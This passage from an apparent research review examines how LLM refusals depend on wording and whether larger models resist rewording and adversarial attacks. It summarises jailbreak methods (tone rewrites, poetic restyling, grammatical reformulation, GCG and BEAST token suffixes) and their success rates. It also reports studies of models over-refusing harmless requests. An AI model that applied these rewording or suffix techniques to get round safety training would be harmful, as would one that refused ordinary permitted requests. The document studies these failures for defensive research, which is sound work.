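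Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. The range was 5% to 12% among the runs at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% among those at temperature 1.

Larsen found flips at temperature 0 while Zhou and colleagues found none, partly because Larsen used a third label, partial compliance. When Larsen merged this label with full compliance, the average share of requests that flipped over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead lowered the share to 11.4%. Another reason is that Larsen ran the judge with some randomness. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9 of those requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for 1 of 643 requests.

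The noise therefore depends on the model, the judge and the labels, so a rate from one study can't be applied to another. Zhou and colleagues found the largest effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they checked only two other models for chance flips. A noise rate of 5%, the low end of Larsen's range at temperature 0, would leave most of Pro's 13-point effect but could account for nearly all of Flash's 5.4 points.

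Noise could also produce a false trend with model size. Larsen found that, within each model, the requests the model complied with more often were also less stable. A small model with more borderline requests than a large one would switch between refusing and complying more often, even if the wording stayed the same. The four models Larsen tested are too similar in size, and come from too many developers, to show whether noise falls as models get larger.

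The results also depend on which requests are tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test set with many copyright requests would therefore make a model look erratic.

### Clusters of harmless paraphrases

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a prompt set, ParaGuard, to test for the opposite error, in which a model refuses one wording of a harmless request but accepts another. They took 2,000 requests from three over-refusal benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering for similar meaning, different wording and a moderate risk score, they had about 10,000 prompts.

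Their measures start from each prompt that a model refused. They find the five most similar prompts that it accepted and score each pair:

confusion score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is how far apart the model's internal representations of the two prompts' words are. Probability shift is the difference in how likely the model considers those words, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how surprising it finds each prompt as a whole. Three summaries follow:

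- The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is its average score over the five pairs, and a model's index is the average over all its refused prompts.
- The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.
- The Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index, which shows whether the confusion is spread evenly or concentrated in some prompts.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
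|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |

Nearly doubling the size of Llama 2 left its refusals just as inconsistent by these measures, and the larger model refused slightly more harmless prompts. Models of about the same size from different developers refused anywhere from 5% to 59% of such prompts. The conditional version of the case for scale, in which safety data matters more than size, predicts this pattern.

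The refusal rates deserve more weight than the confusion scores. The confusion score rises as the two prompts look more different to the model, so a high score might mean that the accepted prompt wasn't a close match. The search for similar prompts also covers everything the model accepted, including paraphrases of other requests. The refusal rates are limited too, because Anonto and colleagues wrapped every prompt in a safety instruction, and Röttger and colleagues had already seen how much the system prompt alone can change Llama 2's refusals.

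### Wider comparisons of size

Very few rewording studies compare models of different sizes, and none isolates the effect of size. OpenAI and Google keep their models' sizes secret, the Llama 2 comparisons cover only 7B and 13B, and the models Larsen tested differ more in developer than in size. Two other studies cover a wider range of sizes, but both use released models whose developers may have trained each size to refuse differently.

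Klerings and colleagues tested eight model families at two sizes each. They wrote 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms, sampled ten replies to each version, and counted an attempt as successful if any of the ten was harmful. They then compared the success rate of the plain command with that of whichever other form worked best. The gap ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu 3 70B to 71 in Apertus 8B.

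The gap was wider in the larger model in three of the eight families (Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek). In Gemma 2, whether scale seems to help or hurt depends on which sizes are compared, because the gap fell from 60 points at 2B to 25 at 9B, then rose at 27B.

Here the same grammatical form was the most dangerous in all 16 models, whereas Zhou and colleagues found no such form. They meant to change the grammar of a command in only one of their four rewordings, the indirect question. They also took one reply at temperature 0, so a wording that works only occasionally would often have looked safe.

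Panda and Rai (2025) tested the longest series of model sizes in *Say It Differently*. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite 512 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each in eleven tones, such as polite, fearful or angry. Their 16 models include seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The table combines the results from all three benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, rewritten | Rise in points | Log-odds shift |
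|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.0% | 73.6% | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.5B | 18.8% | 43.4% | 24.6 | 1.2 |
| 3B | 20.9% | 49.8% | 28.9 | 1.3 |
| 7B | 18.2% | 40.2% | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 14B | 4.5% | 19.5% | 15.0 | 1.6 |
| 32B | 5.9% | 20.3% | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| 72B | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.8 | 1.4 |

The failure rates for rewritten requests are far above the rate for any single tone, so they almost certainly count a request as a failure if any of its eleven versions worked. This exaggerates the effect of rewording at every model size, because the original request had only one chance to work.

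From the smallest model to the largest, the effect of rewording shrinks by five-sixths in percentage points but hardly changes in log-odds. None of the three sets shows a steady decline in log-odds on its own. Larger Qwen models are much safer in every wording, but the series doesn't show that they rely less on wording. The estimate for 72B is the least certain because it rests on only 13 harmful answers to the original requests.

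With Llama, by contrast, the larger model did worse. The 70B model gave harmful answers to 58% of the rewritten requests and the 8B model to 31%, and the log-odds shift was about twice as large for the 70B model. The 70B model is Llama 3.3 and the 8B model is Llama 3.1, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini did better than both, at 14%.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 restyled requests and also found mixed trends with model size. Restyling raised the failure rate by 19 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8 for gpt-oss-120b, but in the GPT-5 line it added less than 1 point for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. The paper suggests that small models may sometimes fail to understand restyled requests. If so,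 some small models' low failure rates reflect poor comprehension rather than better safety training.

### Is a softer request a milder one?

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. A request that sounds gentler may also ask for something less harmful, so the model might be right to answer the indirect versions.

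Karne tested this by grading each answer against the original request. The model refused 344 requests in the bluntest wording but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these requests (86%), two independent graders both found at least one harmful answer. Most of these replies would have helped someone with the original aim.

Zhou and colleagues used a judge to check whether each rewording kept the request's intent, instead of checking the answers. Counting only the approved rewordings lowered the share of requests that failed in at least one wording from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left it unchanged for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Translation into Chinese, which doesn't soften a request, produced the only reliable increase in failures in their test.

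So the objection fails as a general explanation, but it is partly right. Nearly a fifth of Zhou and colleagues' indirect questions had lost the original intent. And a harmful answer doesn't prove that the softer wording gave the model enough evidence of a harmful aim, because an innocent person might have written the same words.

Rewording may still change a request's meaning, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. All models get the same texts, but a more capable model may be better at noticing a change in meaning and may change its answer for a good reason. Greater sensitivity to rewording in a larger model is therefore not always evidence of a shortcut.

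### Changing the training data at a fixed size

Klerings and colleagues also ran an experiment to examine the cause more directly. They first looked at the post-training data of three open model families. Between 59% and 87% of the prompts ended in a command, depending on the family and the training stage. A model trained on such data could learn to associate refusal with commands.

To test this, they trained the 8B base version of Llama 3.1 twice on a general set of instructions in which 1% of the examples taught refusal. The refusal examples were all commands in one run and took varied grammatical forms in the other. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

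| Form of the test request | Refusal examples all commands | Refusal examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Most successful other form | 85% | 13% |
| Average of all eight forms | 41% | 12% |

In the second run, the success rate of the form that had succeeded 85% of the time fell to 8%. Scores on four tests of general ability stayed about the same, but harmful answers to plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this rise likely happened because the second run had fewer refusal examples in command form and the rest of the training data was still mostly commands that the model was supposed to obey.

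In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, they also strengthened an internal feature that responds to commands. The model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in a grammatical form other than a command. Strengthening randomly chosen features produced refusals only 18% of the time. Weakening the command feature had much less effect, and the model then gave harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands it had previously refused. The model used grammar as well as harm to decide whether to refuse.

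Varied refusal examples greatly reduced the model's dependence on grammar without any increase in size. This supports one part of the conditional case for scale, that training data matters. Klerings and colleagues ran the training experiment only at 8B, so they did not test the other part, that a larger model would benefit more from such examples.

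## Tests that change single words in a request

Replacing a single word in a request narrows down which feature the model's refusal depends on. Rewriting the whole request changes many features at once, so if the model switches from refusing to complying, any of them could be the cause.

Zhang and colleagues, whose test of appended alarming words showed that refusals depend on wording, also ran this replacement test. Their eight open models include five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether larger models rely less on surface cues when they refuse.

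### One word replaced by a synonym

The requests came from two benchmarks. OR-Bench is a large collection of harmless requests that look alarming, with a smaller harmful set for comparison. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, pairs its harmless requests with harmful ones that use similar words.

Zhang and colleagues identified the word in each request that contributed most to refusal and replaced it with a synonym without alarming associations, which a separate language model supplied. As a control, they replaced a word that had almost no influence on refusal. Each tested model answered every version ten times, and a judge recorded whether each reply contained an explicit refusal.

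The table shows how many percentage points of refusal each replacement removed in the Qwen3.5 family.

| Qwen3.5 model | Harmful, OR-Bench | Harmful, XSTest | Harmless, OR-Bench | Harmless, XSTest | Inert word, harmless OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15.7 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 2B | 19.5 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 4B | 11.4 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 9B | 9.1 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
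| 27B | 7.6 | 24.2 | 28.7 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Only the first column supports the claim that scale improves robustness. The effect there falls steadily from 2B upwards, and at 27B it is half its size at 0.8B. On the harmful XSTest requests the effect doesn't fall, and its apparent rise may be noise, because the set has only 100 requests and the confidence intervals are wide (5 to 28 points at 0.8B and 14 to 36 at 27B). On harmless OR-Bench requests the effect is largest at 27B.

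### Different starting points

The fall in the first column may come from how often each model refused the original requests. Zhang and colleagues tested each model only on harmful requests that it refused in the original wording. This left 445 requests for the 0.8B model and 623 for the 27B model, so the larger model's set includes many that the smaller one answered.

Larger models also refuse nearly every request in this set. The 4B model refused 98.6% of OR-Bench's harmful requests, and percentage points are a poor measure of change this close to 100%. Suppose a large model drops 7.6 points from 99% and a small one drops 15.7 points from 85%. The large model has the smaller drop in points but the larger shift in log-odds, 2.2 compared with 0.9. These starting rates are invented, but they show that the first column is compatible with word sensitivity that shrinks, stays the same or grows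 as models get larger.

For the harmless OR-Bench requests, the actual starting rates are available, and the models answered nearly the same set of about 250.

| Qwen3.5 model | Refused, original wording | Refused, one word replaced | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 33.1% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 2B | 62.9% | 38.3% | 1.0 |
| 4B | 92.9% | 65.1% | 1.9 |
| 9B | 93.7% | 70.5% | 1.8 |
| 27B | 89.7% | 61.0% | 1.7 |

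On the log-odds scale, the three larger models are about twice as sensitive as the two smaller ones and differ little from each other. Ratios rank the smallest and largest models differently depending on whether one counts refusals or answers. The replacement removed 44% of the smallest model's refusals and 32% of the largest model's, which makes the largest look more robust. It also multiplied the share of requests answered by 1.2 in the smallest model and by 3.8 in the largest, which makes the largest look less robust. The size of a log-odds shift is the same whether one counts refusals or answers.

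The researchers chose the word separately for each model, which weakens this comparison because the models received different edited texts. In another run, all the models received the same edits of harmless OR-Bench requests, though each was again scored only on requests it had refused. Replacing the word lowered refusal by 17 points at 2B, 28 at 4B, and 22 at both 9B and 27B. Neither run shows sensitivity declining with model size.

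### Did the new word mean the same?

In harmful requests, the word that matters most is usually the one that names the harm. For a quarter of the OR-Bench harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues found no synonym that kept the meaning without the alarming association. They replaced a word in 64% of the requests, and the same language model both wrote the substitutes and judged that they kept the meaning.

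Two other models then checked whether the edits kept the request the same. GPT-6 Luna accepted 58% of the harmful edits, and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 71%. They accepted 81% to 97% of the inert-word edits. The inert-word control shows that editing a word is harmless in itself, but its edits changed the meaning less often than the main edits did.

Harmful edits that both judges accepted lowered refusal by 1 to 10 points across the eight models, compared with 8 to 23 points for all the edits. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from edits that made the requests milder. The published ranges for accepted edits pool all eight models, so they don't show whether the trend with size holds when only those edits are counted.

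The judges accepted even fewer of the harmless edits chosen separately for each model, only 33% and 53%. These low rates matter less than they seem to, because the original requests were already harmless and a model that judged intent correctly would have answered them without any edit. The edits that both judges accepted still removed 5 to 20 points.

A model that stops refusing also doesn't always give a harmful answer. After the replacement, the share of harmful replies rose by at most 4 points in any of the eight models. In Qwen3.5 4B, refusals fell by 11.4 points and harmful replies rose by 1.0. At 27B, refusals fell by 7.6 points and harmful replies rose by 0.4, an increase that could be due to chance. The refusal judge counted replies that quietly steered the user towards something safe as non-refusals, which probably explains part of the gap. Milder requests probably explain some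 of the rest.

This experiment gives some practical support to the view that scale helps. The largest Qwen models almost never gave harmful answers to these requests, with or without the alarming word. But whether they explicitly refused still depended on that word, and on harmless requests it did so at least as strongly as in the small models.

### Adding a word that doesn't belong

The appended-word test avoids several of these problems. All the models received the same 130 harmful requests, and the researchers kept only requests that every model had answered at least a fifth of the time, so no model started near 100% refusal. The table shows the effect of adding one irrelevant, alarming word to the end of the request.

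| Qwen3.5 model | Refused, original | Rise in points | Log-odds shift | Requests where the model could identify the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 2B | 22% | 38 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4B | 22% | 37 | 1.6 | 111 |
| 9B | 17% | 46 | 2.1 | 125 |
| 27B | 22% | 49 | 2.2 | 127 |

Here the effect grows with model size in both percentage points and log-odds. The 2B, 4B and 27B models started from the same refusal rate, so this is the fairest comparison of sizes in the study. The 0.8B model's refusal rate may have changed little only because the model barely processed the extra word.

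A capable model may refuse because it treats the added word as part of the request. This happened in a related test on the 4B model with harmless prompts, where nearly 99% of the refusals treated the appended word as part of what the user wanted.

But the last column of the table shows that the larger models could identify the out-of-place word. In a separate chat, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to name the word that had slipped in by accident, and counted the requests where it did so with a probability above 90%. The 0.8B model succeeded on 11 of 130 requests and the 27B model on 127 of 129, yet the 27B model had the largest rise in refusals. A model could therefore identify an irrelevant cue and still use it, just as models in the river comparisons often ignored numbers they could supply themselves.

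These requests were harmful, so the added word pushed the models towards the right decision for a bad reason. A developer who saw only the higher refusal rate might mistake it for better safety.

### An internal signal linked to refusal

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where inside the model a word affects the decision. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that changes as the model processes text. A "direction" is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers, and researchers can measure how far a text moves the state along it.

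To find such a direction, they used 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with one alarming word and one neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and recorded the model's state just before it began its reply. They then subtracted the state for the neutral word from the state for the alarming one. Averaging these differences cancels out what is specific to one prompt or word and leaves what the alarming words have in common.

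Earlier work often compared separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts instead of matched pairs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction found this way can also reflect any other difference between the collections, such as topic or style.

A direction in the model's internal state may correlate with refusal without helping to cause it, so the researchers changed the internal state while leaving the text alone. When they pushed the state backwards along the direction after the model had read an inserted alarming word, refusals fell by 9 to 28 points across the eight models. This cancelled between 41% and 92% of the rise the word had caused. Pushing the state forwards on the original text, without the alarming word, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Random changes of the same magnitude moved refusals by at most 2 points. These results are good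 evidence that the word produces refusals partly by shifting the state along this direction.

The backward push reduced refusal by 10 points in Qwen3.5 0.8B, and by 28, 27, 22 and 25 points in the 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B models. From 2B upwards, this signal's influence on refusal shows no clear trend with size.

Harmful and harmless XSTest requests that both contain "kill" end up at clearly different points along the direction, so it reflects some of a request's meaning as well as any alarming words. Zhang and colleagues add that their experiments don't show that safety training created the direction.

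### Personas and sentence structure

Other small features of a prompt, such as an assigned persona, can also trigger refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 older open models to classify texts, for example by how offensive they were. Some prompts also told the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a woman or a Muslim, which is no reason to refuse the task.

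In the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised Qwen1.5 32B's refusals by 17 points, while Qwen1.5 7B never refused with or without one. Gemma 2's refusals rose by at most 2 points at 2B, 13 at 9B and 4 at 27B. Qwen2.5, a later generation, never refused because of a persona at either 7B or 32B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than its size. The improvement between Qwen generations at the same size suggests that Alibaba changed something in training, though the study's results can't show what.

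Sentence structure is a subtler cue. For *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on simple facts such as which country a city is in. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure (a fixed order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech). Then they asked the models for the same facts using the structure of a different kind of fact.

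| OLMo 2 chat model | Usual structure | Structure from another kind of fact | Paraphrase of the usual sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% |
| 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% |

Larger models were much better at recognising a fact in a paraphrase, but an unfamiliar sentence structure hurt the 13B model as much as the 1B model. When the researchers kept the usual structure but replaced words with antonyms, so that the sentence no longer stated the relationship, all three models still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time. The larger models therefore relied on structure no less than the smaller ones.

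The same researchers tested whether this affects refusals by adding phrases patterned on other kinds of training data to 1,000 harmful requests for the 7B chat model. In the most extreme case, the refusal rate dropped from 40% to 2.5%.

The exact familiar words seem to matter at least as much as the grammatical structure. When Shaib and colleagues kept the structure of that phrase but used synonyms, the model still refused 36% of the time. Phrases patterned on a second kind of data raised refusals in eight of ten comparisons. The researchers ran this test at scale on only one model size, so it provides no evidence about whether larger models' refusals depend less on structure.

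### Same safety data, different sizes

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, avoided the uncertainty about released models' safety training by starting with base models of several sizes, which have had no chat or safety training, and training them all the same way. The training used 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions.

One experiment tested how training can turn a single word into a cue for refusal. Every harmful request in the training data got a reply explaining the danger, but only requests containing a chosen word, such as "steal", also got a stock refusal like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." About 51 of the 256 examples included the stock refusal. After this training, Mistral 7B's answer rate on harmless requests containing the chosen word was 16 to 28 percentage points lower than after training with no stock refusals. The model also answered fewer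 requests containing other alarming words.

The main experiment varied the form of all the safety replies. The table shows how often each model, after training, properly answered harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Model | Stock refusal only | Stock refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 47% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57% | 49% | 76% |
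| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 49% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 52% | 71% |

Most replies in the original safety data had the form in the middle column. With that form, a 72B Qwen model did no better than a 3B one. Removing the stock refusal but keeping the reasons raised the share of requests answered by 19 to 27 percentage points at every size. Moving from the smallest to the largest model in a family changed that share by between −6 and +17 points, depending on the family and the form of the replies.

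This again fits the conditional version of the case for scale. Training dynamics suggest why a model may not use its extra capability. *DeShortcut-Align* tracks a model during reinforcement learning that rewards safe replies. The reward was close to its maximum after about 40 steps, which left little pressure to correct the model's reliance on word cues. Refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100.

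More data doesn't help if it repeats the same pattern. When Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 46% to 18% if the examples contained only stock refusals, but stayed at about 65% if they contained only reasons.

The kind of harmless examples used in training also matters. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the wording of their harmful ones. Their Llama 3 model refused almost all of OR-Bench's hardest harmless requests after training with the general instructions, and 59% after training with the matched ones. However, the matched set also raised the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%.

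Kim and Kim's results also partly support the other half of the conditional version, that larger models make better use of good safety data. After training on reasons only, the larger models gave fewer harmful answers than the smaller ones on one set of plainly harmful requests. The rate fell from 10% to 3% in Gemma 2, from 7% to 3% in Qwen2.5 and from 6% to 2% in Llama 3.1, while the share of harmless requests answered rose or hardly changed. The differences are small and come from one short test, but they appear in all three families. They suggest that size can help a model tell whether a request is harmful or just contains alarming words, once training no longer reinforces reacting to the words.

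## Controlled experiments on series of models of increasing size

Kim and Kim trained models of several sizes on the same safety data but tested them on ordinary requests. To test whether size helps against an attacker, researchers must control training in a similar way and attack every model with equal strength. Howe and colleagues ran such an experiment on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, most of which were classifiers rather than chatbots.

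### Why use classifiers?

The experiment used two model families. The Pythia models differ in size but share an architecture and pretraining text. The Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are newer and better, but Alibaba has disclosed less about their training. To make a classifier, Howe and colleagues replaced the part of the model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 labelled examples of one task.

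| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy, Pythia 7.6M | Accuracy, Pythia 11.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Password match | Whether two strings are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
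| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

These tasks have known right answers, and the attacks don't change those answers. For example, a spam email with ten meaningless tokens added to the end is still spam. A program can therefore count successful attacks by comparing the model's labels with the correct ones, without a judge who might make mistakes.

Even the smallest classifier does well on four of the six tasks without an attack, so its failures under attack on those tasks can be attributed to the attack. For refusals, the range of model sizes that can be compared this way is narrower. On the study's one refusal task, the 0.5B Qwen2.5 chat model refused only 56% of harmful requests before any attack, and only the models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90%.

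The drawback of studying classifiers is that their mistakes are wrong labels, not harmful answers. The results apply most directly to the filters that developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, since many of these are classifiers.

All three attacks add tokens to the text:

- RandomToken, the baseline, tries random tokens until the label changes or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's internal gradients to decide which added tokens to change.
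- BEAST builds up its addition one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates.

### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues first attacked classifiers trained only on their task. Under GCG, the effect of size in the Pythia family depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% for the 7.6M model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher for the 6.7B model than for the 123.7M model. On word length, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

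Accuracy rose by about nine points on both the film review and word length tasks, but only the film review classifiers became harder to attack, so better task performance doesn't explain the pattern.

In Qwen2.5, size seemed to improve robustness on film reviews and the harmlessness task, but it didn't help on spam and had no obvious benefit on the helpfulness task. Robustness also varied less between sizes than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that another reason is the family's huge pretraining dataset, much of it generated by larger models.

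Chance probably accounts for some of the irregularity. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) reported early results from the same project in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*. The Pythia series they used has one pretraining run per size, so they couldn't compare separate runs. Instead, they took several versions of each model from the last 3% of its pretraining and turned each version into a classifier. Using a different version or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. The rise on spam may therefore be partly due to which models happened to be in the series.

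The effect of attack compute was much more regular than that of size. As the attacker spent more, the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line:

log-odds of success = a × log(attack compute) + b

If a is 0.5, four times the compute doubles the odds of success. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra compute raised the attacker's odds by a smaller factor. But a hardly depended on size for GCG on the word length and password tasks, and it was larger in the larger models for BEAST on spam.

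In these results, larger models without safety training are often harder to attack, but not reliably enough for a developer to predict how robust the next model will be.

### The refusal task

The refusal task used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and GPT-4o judged the responses. On this task, the released Qwen2.5 chat models became steadily more resistant to the GCG attack as size increased from 0.5B to 14B parameters.

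Howe and colleagues suggest that this trend is much cleaner because Alibaba gave the chat models safety training. Their adversarial training experiments show that larger classifiers need fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. If safety training works similarly, the same amount would make a larger model more robust than a smaller one. They didn't test this explanation by safety-training chat models themselves, and Alibaba may not have trained every size the same way.

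The trend could also come from differences in the models' refusal rates before the attack. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that each model had initially refused, but this doesn't make the models fully comparable.

Larger models could look much more robust here even if an attack raised the log-odds of a harmful answer equally at every size. Before the attack, the smallest model answered a measured 44% of the requests and the largest answered 2%. If the attack raised the log-odds by 2 in every model, a figure chosen for illustration, those rates would rise to 85% and 13%. If the models still answered every request they had answered before, the attack would have succeeded on 74% of the smallest model's refusals and 11% of the largest model's.

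Panda and Rai's results make this a serious possibility, since the log-odds shift from rewording hardly changed with size in the same model family. The larger models are safer in practice in both studies, but neither study shows that a given rewording or attack shifts their log-odds less.

### How adversarial training works

To control the safety training themselves, Howe and colleagues used adversarial training on the classifiers. Each round had three steps:

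1. Attack a random part of the training set and add 200 attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original training set, with at most 800 from the pool.
3. Save the model and start the next round by attacking this new version.

When the pool grew large, they favoured recent examples and those the model did worst on. They also increased GCG from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops causing mistakes.

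On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, so the classifiers didn't become robust by labelling everything as spam. The unattacked examples in each round probably helped maintain that accuracy, since they play the same role as harmless requests in refusal training.

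### Fewer examples, more compute

Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and so with fewer attacked examples. But they needed more total computation to reach it, because the computation for both training and attacking in each round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

For example, suppose a 12B model needs 5 rounds to reach some level of robustness and a 100M model needs 20. The small model uses four times as many attacked examples. But each round takes 120 times as much compute for the large model, so it uses 30 times as much compute in total.

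A larger model makes better use of each attacked example, which matters when people have to write the examples by hand. If a program can generate as many as the developer wants, a small model takes less compute to protect.

The larger models' sample efficiency seems to come mostly from starting out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so when larger models started out more robust, they kept that advantage but didn't extend it. The 2024 report had suggested that larger models also end up more robust, with the caveat that the small models had received much less training compute. To make the compute more equal, the later experiments trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5.

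Larger models may need fewer examples mainly because they start out more robust. If so, explaining the refusal trend also requires explaining this initial robustness, which did not reliably increase with size on the classification tasks.

### Attacks in unfamiliar places

A classifier that has only seen attacks at the end of a text could learn a shortcut, such as ignoring odd endings. To check for this, Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers against GCG attacks at the end of the text, then tested them with the attack placed elsewhere in the text.

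When the researchers put the added tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness. Smaller models improved more slowly during training, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size, but the researchers ran this test only once because it was expensive.

Size therefore helped the models apply what they had learned to a slightly different attack, but not to a very different one. This is close to what the conditional version of the case for scale predicts. Larger models generalized more broadly from the same examples, but no example showed an attack at the beginning, and no model learned to resist one.

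Changing the attack method between training and testing gave less consistent results. Training against GCG also protected models of every size about equally well against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against RandomToken lowered GCG's success rate on the small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped the large models little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can learn something from seeing any strange endings, whereas large models need more sophisticated attacks to improve further.

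Their 2024 report had found the opposite, with protection against random tokens carrying over to GCG only in the larger models. Howe and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models had learned a more abstract defence. Because the finding reversed within one project, the effect of size on this kind of transfer remains uncertain.

### When both sides double their compute

Attackers and defenders both get more compute over time. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues measured how much adversarial training a classifier had received and how much compute GCG then needed for a 2% chance of success on one input. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where the points for each model size fall roughly along a line. The slope of the line shows how fast the attacker's costs rise:

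attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)^slope

If the slope is 0.7, doubling the defence compute means the attacker needs about 1.6 times (2^0.7) as much compute to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute will therefore succeed more often. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender would have to use about 2.7 times as much. The gap widens as compute grows. A thousandfold increase in defence compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by only about 126.

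At a slope of 1, the attacker and defender could both keep doubling their compute and the attack success rate would stay the same. Every slope Howe and colleagues measured was below 1, at all model sizes, so the attacker had the advantage at any fixed size. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

### Would the defence eventually win?

Howe and colleagues also saw that as models got larger, the attacker needed more compute for a given amount of defence compute. They argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

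Part of that movement occurs simply because training and attacking a larger model take more compute. Suppose one model is 100 times as large as another but no harder to fool, so that after the same number of training rounds, GCG needs the same number of steps to break either one. Each round and each step takes 100 times as much compute on the larger model. At a slope of 0.7, a hundredfold increase in defence compute on the small model would have raised the compute needed for the attack only 25-fold. The larger model's line is therefore four times as high, even though an attacker who also used 100 times as much compute would do as well as before.

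The defence gains on the attack as models grow only if larger models need more attack steps after the same amount of training. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. After adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack in both families, but the sizes differed less in Qwen2.5. The extrapolation is therefore better supported for Pythia, the older family, whose training is less like that of current models. The same arithmetic affects any measure of attack effort in operations, including Ehghaghi and colleagues' figures for attacks on released Qwen2.5 chat models.

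The largest Pythia model, which matters most for the extrapolation, had only five rounds of adversarial training, so its line rests on few points.

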